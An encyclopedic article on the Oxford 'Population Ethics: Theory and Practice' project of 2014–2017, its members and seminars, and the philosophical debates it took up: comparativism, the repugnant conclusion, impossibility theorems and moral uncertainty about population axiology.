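# "Population Ethics: Theory and Practice": the Leverhulme project at Oxford, 2014–2017

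## What was the project, who took part, and what happened at its seminars and workshops?

"Population Ethics: Theory and Practice" was a research project in moral philosophy at the University of Oxford. It began in October 2014 and was planned to run for three years. The philosopher Hilary Greaves directed it with funding from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that supports research. The project was part of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Nick Bostrom had founded in 2005 to bring philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists together to work on large questions about civilisation. Population ethics concerns people whose existence depends on others' choices. The subject is broad because, as Thomas (2016) pointed out in *Topics in Population Ethics*, a doctoral thesis from the project, nearly everything people do has some chance of changing how many people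 eventually exist and who they are.

In population ethics, a *well-being level* is a number for how good a whole life is for the person who lives it, with zero marking a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding. A *population axiology* ranks outcomes from better to worse, including outcomes that differ in who ever lives and how many people do. The *total view* ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being over everyone who ever lives, and the *average view* ranks them by the average. Suppose ten people live in outcome A, each at level 8, and outcome B has the same ten at level 8 plus ten others at level 4. The total rises from 80 in A to 120 in B, while the average falls from 8 to 6. B is therefore better on the total view and worse on the average view, even though the original ten are no worse off and the ten additional people all have lives worth living.

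On the project's website, Population Ethics, the team started from a popular belief, familiar since Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968), that the world has too many people. Whether it does depends partly on how crowding affects the quality of life. It also depends on how much value, if any, an additional life has, and on how to weigh that value against the effects on people who already exist, which is a question for an axiology.

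The team gave three reasons for taking up the subject when it did. First, philosophers had proved several impossibility theorems, each showing that no axiology can satisfy every condition on some list of plausible conditions, so it was a good time to reassess the rival axiologies. Second, many debates in practical ethics and public policy depended on assumptions about population that the participants seldom examined. Third, the practical stakes were high, since the team believed that nobody can take a position on climate policy or health-care priorities without making a controversial assumption about population.

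That last claim is stronger than it may look, because rival theories often recommend the same action. Theron Pummer, a member of the team, gave examples in *How Important Is Population Ethics?* (2014), the post announcing the project on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog. In the first, we can either save 100 million people from malaria for certain or remove a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear war that would kill all seven billion people then alive. Removing the risk saves 700 million existing people in expectation, so we should remove it even on a person-affecting view, which holds that making people happy matters but creating happy people does not in itself make things better. The total view adds a further reason, which is that the war would prevent all future generations. In the second example, the risk is a 1 per cent chance of an equally lethal bioterrorist attack. Removing it saves only 70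 million existing people in expectation, so person-affecting views favour the malaria programme, while the total view still favours removing the risk. One of the project's aims was to find out which real decisions resemble the second example.

Greaves, the principal investigator, had come to ethics from the philosophy of physics. In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Philosopher Hilary Greaves on moral cluelessness, population ethics, probability within a multiverse*, she said that practical questions about how to act had first drawn her to philosophy. The website lists Bostrom and Teruji Thomas as her colleagues. Bostrom was FHI's director and is best known for his work on existential risk. Thomas, a research fellow, studied the impossibility theorems and the possibility that moral comparisons are vague. The same page lists Toby Ord, Pummer, John Cusbert, Simon Beard and Daniel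 Cohen as former members. Thomas called the project an "intellectual home" during a doctorate supervised by Greaves and Ralf Bader and funded mostly by a studentship from the Arts and Humanities Research Council.

Neither the project's website nor its page on the Oxford Faculty of Philosophy's site gives the size of the Leverhulme grant. Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), the institute's final report, breaks down FHI's income for 2005–2016 but does not list the grant, attributing all the income to the Oxford Martin School, the reinsurer Amlin and private donors. Sandberg mentions the project in one sentence, in a list of teams that researchers set up as FHI grew.

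### The seminar and the workshops

The project's website lists no events, and no programme appears to survive for a workshop under the project's own name. Records do survive of a graduate seminar and several academic meetings. Members of the project spoke at or organised these meetings, but none of the announcements describes the meetings as the project's own.

According to Greaves's home page, she taught the seminar, "Population Ethics", with Ord and Pummer in Trinity Term 2015, Oxford's summer term. The handout for the third class, Greaves's *Week 3* (2015), begins with slogans from the philosopher Jan Narveson, who held that morality is about making people happy and that the size of a population is a matter of taste. Greaves then asks what theory lies behind the slogans. One answer is to count only some people's interests when ranking outcomes, and she took the class through three ways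 of doing so. Presentists count the people who exist now, actualists count everyone who actually exists at some time, and necessitarians count those who will exist whichever option the agent chooses.

Simple cases raised problems for each view. Against necessitarianism, Greaves asked the class to imagine three options. In the first, one group lives at level 10 and another at level 1. In the second, both groups live at level 9. In the third, only the first group ever exists. Because the third option is available, the second group need not exist, so the necessitarian ignores its members' welfare. The necessitarian must then prefer the first option to the second, even though it gives each member of the first group only one point more and each member of the second group eight points less.

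Actualism has a different problem. Suppose an agent can leave one person at level 10, or raise that person to 11 by also creating someone at level −100. If the agent declines, the sufferer never exists and does not count, so declining was wrong. If the agent goes ahead, the sufferer exists and does count, so going ahead was wrong. Whichever option the agent takes is wrong, and the other would have been right. This suggests that the value of an option should not depend on whether anyone chooses it.

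Greaves presented her own work on population ethics in Stockholm that autumn. Her talk "Comparing existence and nonexistence" opened *Well-being and population ethics* (2015), a workshop held at the Institute for Futures Studies on 19 and 20 October, and Graham Oddie of the University of Colorado Boulder replied to it. Beard asked whether the lifetime well-being of persons is all that matters in a population axiology. Thomas spoke on "Indeterminacy and repugnance", a title that refers to the repugnant conclusion, the claim that for any population of excellent lives there is a better and much larger one in which every life is barely worth living. The workshop was part of *Valuing future lives*, a Swedish project that Krister Bykvist led from 2015 to 2018, funded by the Swedish Research Council. Greaves returned to the institute in November 2016 for *Epistemic utility theory meets population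 ethics* (2016), a workshop on how to compare states of mind that contain opinions on different numbers of propositions. That problem has the same structure as comparing populations of different sizes, and it has its own version of the repugnant conclusion.

Pummer, who had by then moved to the University of St Andrews, organised the *Oxford Workshop on Personal Identity and Ethics* at St Anne's College on 20 November 2015. Beard was among the speakers. The announcement on PhilEvents, an online calendar for philosophers, lists no sponsor.

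Beard, by then at Cambridge, had a larger part in the colloquium *Population and Ethics*, organising it with Elizabeth Finneron-Burns of Oxford. It met at Cumberland Lodge in Windsor Great Park on 26 September 2016. The sponsors were Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and two learned societies, one for economics and one for population studies, but not the Leverhulme Trust. Philosophers, demographers and policy makers discussed why people have children, ageing societies, the effect of human numbers on other species, and whether an optimum population exists. The colloquium came closest of all these meetings to the "practice" in the project's title. The economist Partha Dasgupta gave the keynote, according to CSER.

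### Can existing be better for a person than never existing?

Greaves devoted the fifth week of the Oxford seminar, and later her Stockholm talk, to this question. Philosophers who answer yes are *comparativists*. The answer matters because of the Pareto principle, by which an outcome that is better for someone and worse for no one is better overall. If a good life is better for the person who lives it than never existing, then adding a happy person while leaving everyone else alone improves the world, which is a problem for person-affecting views.

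Denying comparativism also creates problems. It becomes harder to explain why anyone has a reason not to create a miserable life. It also becomes harder to compare a future full of blissful people with one full of entirely different people in torment. Nobody lives in both, so without comparativism the blissful future is better for nobody, and some person-affecting theorists hold that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone.

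John Broome, an Oxford philosopher who had once supervised Thomas, argued that comparativism cannot be true. Suppose it were better for a woman to live than never to have lived. Then, if she had never lived, that would have been worse for her. But in that case, Broome wrote, "there would have been no her for it to be worse for". In the week 5 handout Greaves rebuilt the argument from two premises about sentences of the form "A is better for X than B", where A and B are possible worlds and X is a person:

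- *Existence Commitment*: such a sentence is true only if X exists.
- *Limited Invariance*: if such a sentence is true in any possible world, it is true in A and also in B.

Suppose the comparison is true in some world. By Limited Invariance it is true in both A and B, and by Existence Commitment X must exist in both. So if X is missing from either, the comparison is not true in any world.

The case for Existence Commitment is that calling one world better for a person than another seems to assert a relation between the two worlds and the person, and a relation cannot hold of something that does not exist, just as nobody can have kicked a dog unless there is a dog. To support Limited Invariance, Greaves referred back to the third week's discussion of actualism, which had shown the problems that arise when the ranking of options depends on which option is chosen. She also noted that a stronger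 invariance principle, on which a true comparison is true in every possible world, would together with Existence Commitment imply that comparisons hold only for people who exist necessarily. No ordinary person does, so it would not even be true that a long and happy life is better for someone than a short and painful one. A defender of Broome's argument therefore has to restrict the principle to A and B, and it is not obvious what justifies this restriction.

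Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz keep Existence Commitment and reject Limited Invariance. On their account, if a woman exists and has a good life, existing is better for her than never existing. If she had never existed, that comparison would not have been true, and her nonexistence would not have been worse for her. This avoids the absurdity Broome feared, which arises only if the comparison also holds in a world without her.

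This reply requires a revised Pareto principle, which the handout also supplies. A is better than B if two conditions hold: A would be better for everyone in A if A came about, and A would be better for everyone in B if B came about. If the blissful future came about, it would be better for its inhabitants than the alternative, in which they are absent. If the future of torment came about, the blissful one would have been better for the people in torment. The principle therefore ranks the blissful future as better, as it should. The drawback is that what is better for a person then depends on which world is actual, and the actualist's troubles in the third week are a reason to be wary of this dependence.

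Other comparativists reject Existence Commitment. Melinda Roberts assigns a person well-being level zero in any world where that person does not exist, so a life at level 5 is better than non-existence because 5 exceeds 0. Bykvist answered that "well-being presupposes being", so someone who never exists has no level, not even zero. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2015), in *On the social and personal value of existence*, accept that point but still defend the comparison. In their view, a world can be better or worse for a person who has no well-being level in it, because facts about what is better for someone do not reduce to facts about levels. They conclude, against Broome, that never existing can be worse for a merely possible person.

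Greaves was not satisfied with either version, because both deny the premise without showing what is wrong with the grammatical argument for it. She suggested that the grammar may mislead. A parent who does something "for the sake of" the children is not committed to the existence of objects called sakes. Similarly, "better for X" might express a relation between two worlds only, with X helping to specify which relation it is. She left open whether this would remove the need for X to exist. She also offered the class an intuition that favours comparativism. A guardian angel who acts only in the interest of a sister you never had would surely want her to exist if her life would be wonderful, and not if it would be terrible. Greaves thought that defining "better for her" by the angel's preferences might get the order of explanation backwards, but that the preferences are still evidence that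 the comparison makes sense.

The hosts in Stockholm were involved in the dispute themselves, since Bykvist accepts Broome's conclusion and Arrhenius, a member of the same Swedish project, had co-written one of the main replies. Greaves went on to develop her position with Cusbert, and Pummer's *The Worseness of Nonexistence* cites a 2016 paper by the two of them as a defence of comparativism. Their chapter *Comparing existence and non-existence*, which Oxford University Press published in 2022 in a volume on Derek Parfit's legacy, makes a more limited claim. They argue that what they call the Metaphysical Argument fails because it proves too much: it implies that no world is better than any other for any person. The 2015 handout had noted the same danger in unrestricted invariance. They also propose an analysis on which such comparisons do not express a three-place relation. Existence might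 still not be better for anyone than non-existence, but in their view this argument cannot be the reason.

Thomas considered the same problem in a setting that involves risk. One way to judge a population is to ask what a self-interested person would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which life would be theirs. When populations differ in size, that person may not exist, so using this method requires answering "the risky existential question", Thomas's name for the question of what a chance of non-existence is worth to an individual. Thomas explored several answers for those who think life and non-existence are incomparable, and found all of them problematic. This is some evidence that denying comparativism causes problems well beyond the example of bliss and torment.

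### What became of the people and the institutes

Greaves's next post was at the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), a new centre at Oxford for philosophers and economists working on how to do the most good. She gives her years as founding director as 2017 to 2022, while the institute's *History of GPI* dates its founding to 2018. GPI's publication list marks Greaves and Thomas as staff, but not Ord, Pummer or Cusbert, who also appear on it. Ord and Cusbert wrote with people at the institute, and Pummer edited a book with Greaves on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to try to do as much good as possible. Pummer was also the sole author of a GPI working paper, *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* (2024), and gave the institute's Parfit Memorial Lecture under the same title in June 2024.

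At least two members of the Leverhulme project went on to work at GPI, where population ethics remained one of the subjects, but this does not show that the project gave rise to the institute. GPI's history does not mention the project, and in 2018 Wiblin and Harris described the institute's mission more broadly, as developing effective altruism within academia. The economist Eva Vivalt, who succeeded Greaves, credited her in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* with building a research community in philosophy and economics. GPI closed at the end of July 2025.

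The Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's fundraising and hiring in 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff contracts, and closed the institute on 16 April 2024. Sandberg, who worked there and warns that his account is not unbiased, blames a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" and reports that it once took 308 emails to get a small, already approved grant transferred to the institute.

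## Can any ranking of populations avoid the repugnant conclusion at an acceptable price?

In *Population axiology* (2017), Greaves surveyed the rankings philosophers had proposed and found a serious objection to each. She concluded that choosing a ranking appears to mean choosing which intuition one is least unwilling to give up. The repugnant conclusion is the usual place to start, because the simplest ranking implies it.

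### Totals, averages and critical levels

The repugnant conclusion follows from the total view by arithmetic. Ten billion people at level 100 have a combined well-being of one trillion. If a life at level 1 is barely worth living, then any population of more than a trillion such lives has a higher total and, on the total view, is better. Making the first population larger or happier raises the number of such lives needed to exceed its total, but some number is always enough. The argument assumes that well-being adds up like ordinary numbers, so that enough small amounts exceed any large one.

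The average view avoids this result but has another fault. Suppose ten people live at level 100. Adding one person at −10, a life worth avoiding, lowers the average to 90. Adding ten people at level 10, whose lives are worth living, lowers it to 55. The average view therefore ranks adding the miserable person above adding the ten. Gustaf Arrhenius gave the name *sadistic conclusion* to the claim that adding people with bad lives is sometimes better than adding people with good ones. The average view also conflicts with the *mere addition principle*, which holds that adding people with lives worth living, while leaving everyone else as they were, never makes an outcome worse. Many philosophers are willing to give up that principle, but Greaves found its failure puzzling, since the extra people are if anything glad to be alive and are hurting nobody.

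Some theorists have tried a compromise in which an extra life counts for less as the population grows. In one version of Yew-Kwang Ng's theory, which Thomas used as an example, the score of a population of n people is its average well-being multiplied by 1 − 0.99ⁿ. For small populations this factor grows almost in proportion to n, so the ranking resembles the total view. For large populations it is close to 1, so the ranking resembles the average view. The theory avoids the repugnant conclusion because no number of lives at level 1 can score more than 1, but it still implies the sadistic conclusion. If 1,000 people are at level 100, adding one person at −10 gives a score of about 99.9, while adding 1,000 people at level 10 gives about 55.

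Theodore Sider showed that a ranking can avoid both conclusions, though he meant his only as a proof of possibility. His formula lists the people with good lives from best off to worst off and divides each person's well-being by a higher power of some number greater than 1. If that number is 1.1, the best-off person's well-being counts in full, the next person's is divided by 1.1, the next by 1.21, and so on. Any number of lives at level 1 then adds up to less than 11. But the formula gives more weight to the better off. Two people at 100 and 20 score about 118, while two people at 61 each score about 116, although the second pair has more total well-being and perfect equality. Greaves called this unacceptable, since even people who give equality no weight do not think inequality is positively good.

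Critical-level views subtract a fixed amount from each life before adding up:

value = number of people × (average well-being − critical level)

With a critical level of 20, a life at level 1 contributes −19, so no number of such lives can outrank a population of excellent ones. But the sadistic conclusion follows again. Ten people at level 100 have a value of 800. Adding one person at −10 reduces it to 770, while adding ten people at level 10 reduces it to 700.

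A weaker version of the repugnant conclusion also remains, in which the lives are barely above the critical level instead of barely worth living. Ten billion people at level 100 now have a value of 800 billion, so more than 800 billion people at level 21 would be better. If level 21 is still a poor life, this is hardly an improvement on the total view. A defender can raise the critical level to 50, so that the lives in the larger population are fairly good. But then adding a person at −10 lowers the value by 60 points, and adding 61 people at level 49 lowers it by 61, so it is better to add one miserable person than 61 people with fairly good lives.

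Broome's response, which Greaves covered in the sixth week of the Oxford seminar, is that there is a single critical level, but its position is vague within a range that starts at zero. One outcome is determinately better than another only if it is better for every candidate level in the range. It is then vague whether the repugnant conclusion is true, and also whether the sadistic conclusion is true. Greaves was not convinced that this was any better than calling the outcomes incomparable.

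### Person-affecting views

Many people reject the total view's starting point, that an extra happy person makes the world better. Their *neutrality intuition* is that adding a person without affecting anyone else makes the world neither better nor worse. The obvious way to state this is that the worlds with and without the extra person are equally good.

Broome showed that adding a person cannot always leave a population exactly as good as before. If adding someone at welfare level 5 and adding the same person at level 100 each produced a result exactly as good as the original population, the two results would be equally good. But the second is plainly better, since it is better for the added person and worse for nobody.

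A defender of neutrality can retreat to saying that the worlds with and without the extra person are *incomparable*: neither is better, and they are not equally good either. This blocks Broome's argument, because two outcomes can both be incomparable with a third while one of them is better than the other. It leads to another difficulty, though, which Broome calls greedy neutrality and which Greaves set out for the seminar with four-point lives:

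- In A, everyone is at level 4 except one person at level 6.
- B is the same as A, with an extra person at level 1.
- C has the same people as B, but everyone is at level 4.

The neutrality intuition implies that A and B are incomparable. C is better than B because the same people exist and their well-being is higher in total and more equal. If A were better than C, it would also be better than B, which it is not. So A is not better than C. Yet C differs from A only in that someone has lost two points and an extra person exists. That person's existence should be neutral, but it has cancelled the loss. Greaves cautioned that this may not be what people had in mind by neutrality, but that this does not make it implausible.

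The more incomparability a theory allows, the fewer outcomes it can rank. David Heyd treats any two outcomes with different populations as incomparable, while Ralf Bader does so only when the populations differ in size. On both views, adding one person does not make the outcome worse, even if it turns everyone else's life from bliss to hell. Greaves thought some incompleteness in the ranking was plausible, but not this much.

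The alternative is to keep a complete ranking but count only some people, as presentists, actualists and necessitarians do. Presentism fails in a case Greaves calls "future bliss or hell", a choice between a blissful future and a hellish one. Nobody in either future exists yet, so the presentist must call the two equally good, which is absurd.

Other person-affecting theorists try to minimise harm. They define a person's harm in an outcome as the gap between that person's well-being there and the highest level they could have in any of the options. Suppose the options are to have no child or to have a child at level 50. Nobody is harmed either way, so the options are equally good, as the neutrality intuition suggests. Now add a third option in which the same child would be at level 80. Having the child at level 50 now involves a harm of 30, so it is worse than having no child.

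Greaves went through with her class the standard objections to letting the ranking of two options depend on whether a third is available, and gave a reply to each. One objection is that comparing options two at a time can then produce a circular ranking, whereas "better than" cannot be circular. The defender can answer that each set of options has its own ranking, that none of these rankings is circular, and that anyone who dislikes calling them "betterness" may use another word. Another objection is that a person with circular preferences would pay for a series of exchanges that leaves them where they started. The reply is that a person who foresees this can refuse. A further objection is that nobody knows exactly which options are available, and the reply is that this uncertainty can be treated like any other.

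These replies have some force, and Christopher Meacham and Larry Temkin have argued that dependence on the available options may be a virtue. But the objections to what harm-minimising theories imply remain. It seems wrong that we should avoid creating someone with an excellent life only because that life could have been better. The simple form of the theory also ranks a blissful future and a mediocre one as equal whenever their inhabitants are different people, since nobody in either could have been better off in the other. Meacham avoids this result by pairing the people in one outcome with counterparts in the other.

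### What the impossibility theorems prove

Derek Parfit, who brought the repugnant conclusion to philosophers' attention in 1984, hoped that someone would eventually find a satisfactory axiology, which he called Theory X. The impossibility theorems give reason to doubt that one exists. A simple argument shows how they work. Suppose a trillion people at well-being level 1 are added to a population of ten billion at level 100. By the mere addition principle, the result is no worse and so, if the two outcomes are comparable, at least as good. If everyone then moves to level 2, total well-being rises from 2 trillion to 2.02 trillion and inequality disappears, which looks like an improvement. The argument therefore ranks a huge population of drab lives above the original ten billion.

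Anyone who rejects mere addition can escape this argument, so Arrhenius looked for conditions that are harder to reject, and produced six theorems. According to Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, no axiology satisfies all five of these:

- *Egalitarian dominance*: if two populations are the same size, and the members of the first are all equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
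- *General non-extreme priority*: for some number of people, giving them all excellent lives instead of barely good ones is at least as good as making one other person slightly better off.
- *Non-elitism*: a slight loss to one person is acceptable if it brings enough worse-off people up to that person's new level.
- *Weak non-sadism*: there is some number of bad lives such that adding them is never better than adding lives worth living, however many of those there are.
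- *Weak quality addition*: whoever else exists, there is some number of excellent lives and some number of terrible lives such that adding the excellent ones is at least as good as adding the terrible ones together with any number of barely good ones.

Thomas found an error in the proof, but thought that a slight and uncontroversial strengthening of the conditions would repair it.

The total view fails only the last condition. A billion people at level −100 and more than 1.1 trillion people at level 1 have a combined total above one trillion, so they outrank ten billion people at level 100. Arrhenius calls this kind of result the *very repugnant conclusion*. It holds however many people suffer, and however badly, as long as there are also enough barely good lives.

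Every theorem so far includes among its conditions the denial of the repugnant conclusion or of a close relative. Greaves pointed out that accepting all of these conclusions therefore escapes every theorem, since the total view satisfies the remaining conditions. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, recommended accepting the repugnant conclusion because several lines of argument lead to it and only an unsupported intuition, open to several kinds of distortion, stands against it. Escaping Arrhenius's 2011 theorem in this way is harder to defend, because it also requires accepting the very repugnant conclusion. Arrhenius noted that someone who gives suffering more weight than happiness could accept the repugnant conclusion and reject the very repugnant one.

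Simon Knutsson instead objects to general non-extreme priority. If the "one other person" in this condition is suffering, the condition allows gains to people who are already happy to outweigh that person's relief. Knutsson considers such trade-offs immoral and therefore does not regard the theorems as a problem. The drawback of his position is that no number of people raised from barely good to excellent lives can make up for one sufferer being slightly worse off.

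Arrhenius (2017), in *Précis Population Ethics*, argued that the theorems apply to any moral theory on which well-being matters when other things are equal, not only to utilitarianism. Some versions of the theorems replace "is better than" with "ought to choose rather than", so a theory without an axiology faces much the same difficulty.

More recent work has clarified the conflict without resolving it. Sakamoto's *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) constructs rankings that avoid both conclusions while treating people impartially, favouring transfers from rich to poor, counting any gain that leaves nobody worse off as an improvement, and changing smoothly with well-being. One ranking adds two quantities. The first increases with total well-being but never passes a fixed ceiling. The second is the geometric mean of everyone's well-being (the nth root of the n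 levels multiplied together), which drops to zero if anyone is at or below level zero. If the ceiling is 1, a trillion people at level 100 score about 101, but adding one person at level 0 reduces the score to at most 1. Sakamoto considers this fragility unacceptable.

The same paper contains a new impossibility theorem for slightly stronger demands. One is to avoid the weaker repugnant conclusion that critical-level views imply. The other is that if one group is better than another, adding the better group to an existing population must be at least as good as adding the worse one. In effect, people whom a choice does not affect should not influence how we rank the options. No ranking can meet both demands along with the requirements of equity, efficiency and smoothness, provided that there is at least one population that adding a person at some level would make neither better nor worse.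 Sakamoto therefore sees a choice between accepting the weaker repugnant conclusion and giving up independence from unaffected people.

### Thomas's replies to the theorems

Thomas's thesis, written before Greaves's survey appeared, contains the project's most detailed attempt to resist Arrhenius's six theorems. Four of them depend on an assumption Thomas calls Small Steps: a finite series of small reductions can take us from a blissful life to a drab one. If enough extra people can compensate for the small drop in quality of life at each step, the series ends in the repugnant conclusion.

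To show that the theorems need this assumption, Thomas described a theory on which a life has two components, nicknamed love and money. Any amount of love is worth more than any amount of money. Drab lives contain only money, while blissful lives contain some love. The theory ranks populations by total love and uses total money to break ties. No number of drab lives can outrank a blissful one, but more people can always make up for a small loss of quality, provided that a "small" loss means a loss of money only. The theory satisfies every condition of the four theorems except Small Steps.

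Arrhenius defends the assumption by suggesting that there are only finitely many well-being levels between any two. If there are infinitely many, he thinks we can pick a finely spaced selection of them and apply the proof to that. Thomas replies that this merely restates the assumption, since on the love-and-money theory no such selection leads from blissful lives to drab ones in small steps.

Thomas was nevertheless uneasy about relying on this reply, and gave a good argument for Small Steps. One life has a hundred years of intense pleasure followed by one neutral minute, and another has one minute of that pleasure followed by a hundred neutral years. We can turn the first life into the second by replacing pleasure with neutral experience one millisecond at a time. This takes about three trillion steps, but each is surely small.

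The other assumption common to the theorems is what Arrhenius calls the inequality aversion condition: small gains to enough badly-off people can make up for large losses to the well-off. The simple argument above used it to move from levels 100 and 1 to level 2. Thomas doubted that the condition had much to do with equality. The ordinary total view and the love-and-money theory both value a unit of well-being equally no matter who receives it, so they have the same attitude to inequality, but only the total view satisfies the condition. It is also not obvious that barely perceptible benefits, even to a vast number of people, could make up for the loss of all real joy in the world. Arrhenius prefers to derive the condition from non-elitism, which is more plausible, but that derivation again relies on Small Steps.

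Thomas's last reply grants Small Steps and compares the theorems to the *sorites* puzzle. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but if we repeat the step often enough, we have to call a single grain a heap. Most philosophers blame the vagueness of "heap", and "better than" may be vague too. Thomas imagines ranking populations by the number of very good lives minus the number of very bad ones, with ties broken by total well-being. The principle that more people can make up for a small drop in quality then fails at just one point, where lives stop being very good. If that point is vague, the principle has no definite counterexample, which would explain why it seems true at every step.

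Arguments of this form can be sound. Mathematicians use the same step-by-step reasoning to prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n², and nobody suspects vagueness there. Thomas answers that the repugnant conclusion, unlike the result about odd numbers, conflicts with a strong intuition, and that moral language is full of vague terms. Vagueness is therefore a reasonable diagnosis for anyone already confident that the repugnant conclusion is false, but it gives others little reason to reject that conclusion.

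Late in life Parfit proposed a theory of this kind, the "imprecise lexical view". On this view, each life worth living adds value that does not diminish as the population grows, but many excellent lives are better than any number of much poorer ones. Thomas argued that these claims conflict when outcomes are uncertain. Let A be a world of excellent lives, Z a larger world of barely good ones, and Z+ a world like Z with ten times as many people. Suppose a gamble will almost certainly produce Z but has a tiny chance of producing A. If that chance is small enough, a guarantee of Z+ is surely better than the gamble.

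Suppose this is so when the chance of A is one in a hundred. Then the gap in value between Z and A cannot be vastly greater than the gap between Z and Z+, or the chance of A would make the gamble worth taking. To be safe, Thomas allowed the first gap to be up to a million times greater than the second. If the value of extra lives does not diminish, a world like Z+ with a trillion times as many people exceeds Z by about a trillion times as much as Z+ does. That world is then better than A, and the imprecise lexical view is false. The argument relies only on rough comparisons, so vagueness does not save the view.

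A defender could insist that any chance of A, however small, is worth more than the guarantee. That is hard to believe and gives up one of the standard axioms of decision theory. The love-and-money theory has the same problem, because when it is extended to gambles in the natural way, the slightest chance of more love outweighs any amount of money. Thomas acknowledged that the models in the thesis "do not seem very promising in themselves" and that some pessimism was still warranted.

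### The 2021 statement

In 2021, 29 philosophers, economists and others, including Zuber, Venkatesh, Greaves, Ord, Broome and Ng, published a joint statement in *Utilitas* titled *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* They agreed that an approach to population ethics is not inadequate simply because it implies the repugnant conclusion. They also agreed that we should not doubt that ethics is coherent just because the conclusion follows from many plausible principles, and that a theory's other properties matter and may be decisive. They did not endorse the repugnant conclusion or the total view.

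The signatories have different reasons. Some distrust the intuition, because people are bad at imagining very large numbers and may picture a life "barely worth living" as a bad one. Some doubt that the idea of a life worth living is clear enough for the conclusion to mean anything. Others point out that populations may never be large enough for the problem to arise in practice.

They also argue that the average view has a repugnant implication of its own when other people already exist. Suppose 1,000 people already live at level −100. Adding ten people at level 100 raises the average to about −98, while adding 10,000 people at level 1 raises it to about −8, so the average view favours adding the 10,000 barely good lives. If every ranking has some result like this, such results cannot count against the total view in particular. Sakamoto replied that they are not necessarily counterintuitive.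 The example supports this, because when most people are in misery, it is less clear that adding a few excellent lives would be better.

Dean Spears announced the statement online in *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary* (2021), and some readers objected to its form. One complained of "a problematic whiff of an appeal to authority", since the paper collected existing arguments and added a list of distinguished names. Spears answered that the paper took a substantive position and that joint statements are normal in other fields. Another reader defended it as a way to draw attention to decades-old arguments that no journal would publish again as new.

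The statement concerns only the repugnant conclusion. Arrhenius had designed his 2011 theorem for readers who already accept that conclusion, so one of its conditions rules out the very repugnant conclusion instead. Thomas also found such stronger versions more troubling than the original. A philosopher who agrees with the whole statement therefore still has to decide whether enough barely good lives could make up for a billion people in agony.

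## How should one choose while unsure which ranking is right?

The rival rankings differ on the second example in Pummer's post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, a choice between saving 100 million people from malaria and removing a 1 per cent chance of a bioterrorist attack that would kill everyone. Removing the risk saves 30 million fewer existing people in expectation, so preventing the malaria deaths is better if only existing people count. But if 100 billion people would have lived later, removing the risk also saves a billion future lives in expectation, which on the total view far outweighs the 30 million.

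Pummer thought it likely that the theoretical problems were important in practice and extremely hard, in which case people would have to act without knowing the answer. In *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) worked out what one well-known rule for such situations implies. They noted that looking more closely at the facts sometimes, though not always, removes the disagreement. For example, living standards have risen over the centuries, so further generations at today's level would raise the average across all of history, and the average view might then favour human survival too.

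### Expected moral value

Someone who is unsure which axiology is correct has a *credence* in each, a number from 0 to 1 that represents how likely they think it is to be true. Greaves and Ord asked how to turn these credences into a single ranking to act on.

Some philosophers answer that we should act on the true axiology, but this does not help someone who does not know which axiology is true. Others recommend following one's favourite theory, the one with the highest credence. If there are many candidates, the favourite may have a credence of only 10 per cent, and following it can mean choosing an option that one is 90 per cent sure is much worse. The advice also depends on how we count theories. Suppose someone has 40 per cent credence in the total view and 60 per cent in a person-affecting view. If we divide the person-affecting view into two versions with 30 per cent each, the total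 view becomes the favourite, although the person's opinions have not changed. Acting on the theory one outright believes has the same fault, and gives no guidance to people who are too unsure to believe any theory.

Greaves and Ord preferred to treat uncertainty about value in the way that decision theorists usually treat uncertainty about facts. The *expected moral value* of an option is the average of its values on the different theories, weighted by credence:

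expected moral value = (credence in theory 1 × value on theory 1) + (credence in theory 2 × value on theory 2) + …

The rule ranks options by this number, which reflects both how likely each theory is and how much is at stake according to it. People lock their bicycles for a similar reason. Theft on any given day is unlikely, but losing the bicycle would be far worse than the trouble of locking it.

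The calculation needs a common scale, and the theories do not obviously provide one. Greaves and Ord compared a population A of four people at level 50 with a population B of sixteen people at level 25. B has the higher total, 400 against 200, and A has the higher average. With equal credence in the total and average views, B seems to win by 87.5, which is half of B's lead of 200 in the total minus half of A's lead of 25 in the average. But we can multiply the average view's numbers by a million without changing its ranking, just as we can give the same length in metres or in micrometres. A then scores 50 million on the average view and B scores 25 million, so A wins overall by about 12.5 million.

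Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, rejects the rule partly for this reason. Suppose a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness. If we use plain totals and averages, the rule recommends the policy to anyone who is less than 99.9999999916 per cent confident in the average view. We could multiply the average view's numbers by some large constant, but Hedden sees no principled way to choose that constant.

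Greaves and Ord described several possible ways to fix the scale. If two theories match on part of the subject, that part can anchor the comparison. The total view and presentism, for example, can assign the same value to helping someone who already exists and differ only on whether future people count. Structural methods instead ignore the theories' content and equalise the spread of their values, for instance by putting the best and worst options the same distance apart on every theory. Moral theories may also share a scale from the start, in which case there are many versions of the average view, some giving everything more importance than others. Or each person may have to settle on some exchange rate but be free to choose which. The paper's main result holds whichever of these is right, as long as some exchange rate exists and does not vary with population size.

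### Why large numbers favour the total view

As the number of people involved grows, the total view eventually determines the choice for anyone whose credence in it is above zero, because its stakes grow without limit relative to those of the rival views. In some cases the total view's stakes keep growing while the rivals' stay below a ceiling, and in others the total view's stakes stay the same while the rivals' shrink towards zero. In the example of A and B, if we keep the version of the average view that favoured A and add people at level 25 to B, B wins again once it has slightly more than a million members. A different exchange rate would change the number required, but some number would still be enough. Hedden's complaint about arbitrary constants therefore does not affect the result for very large populations, though it does matter for whether actual populations are large enough.

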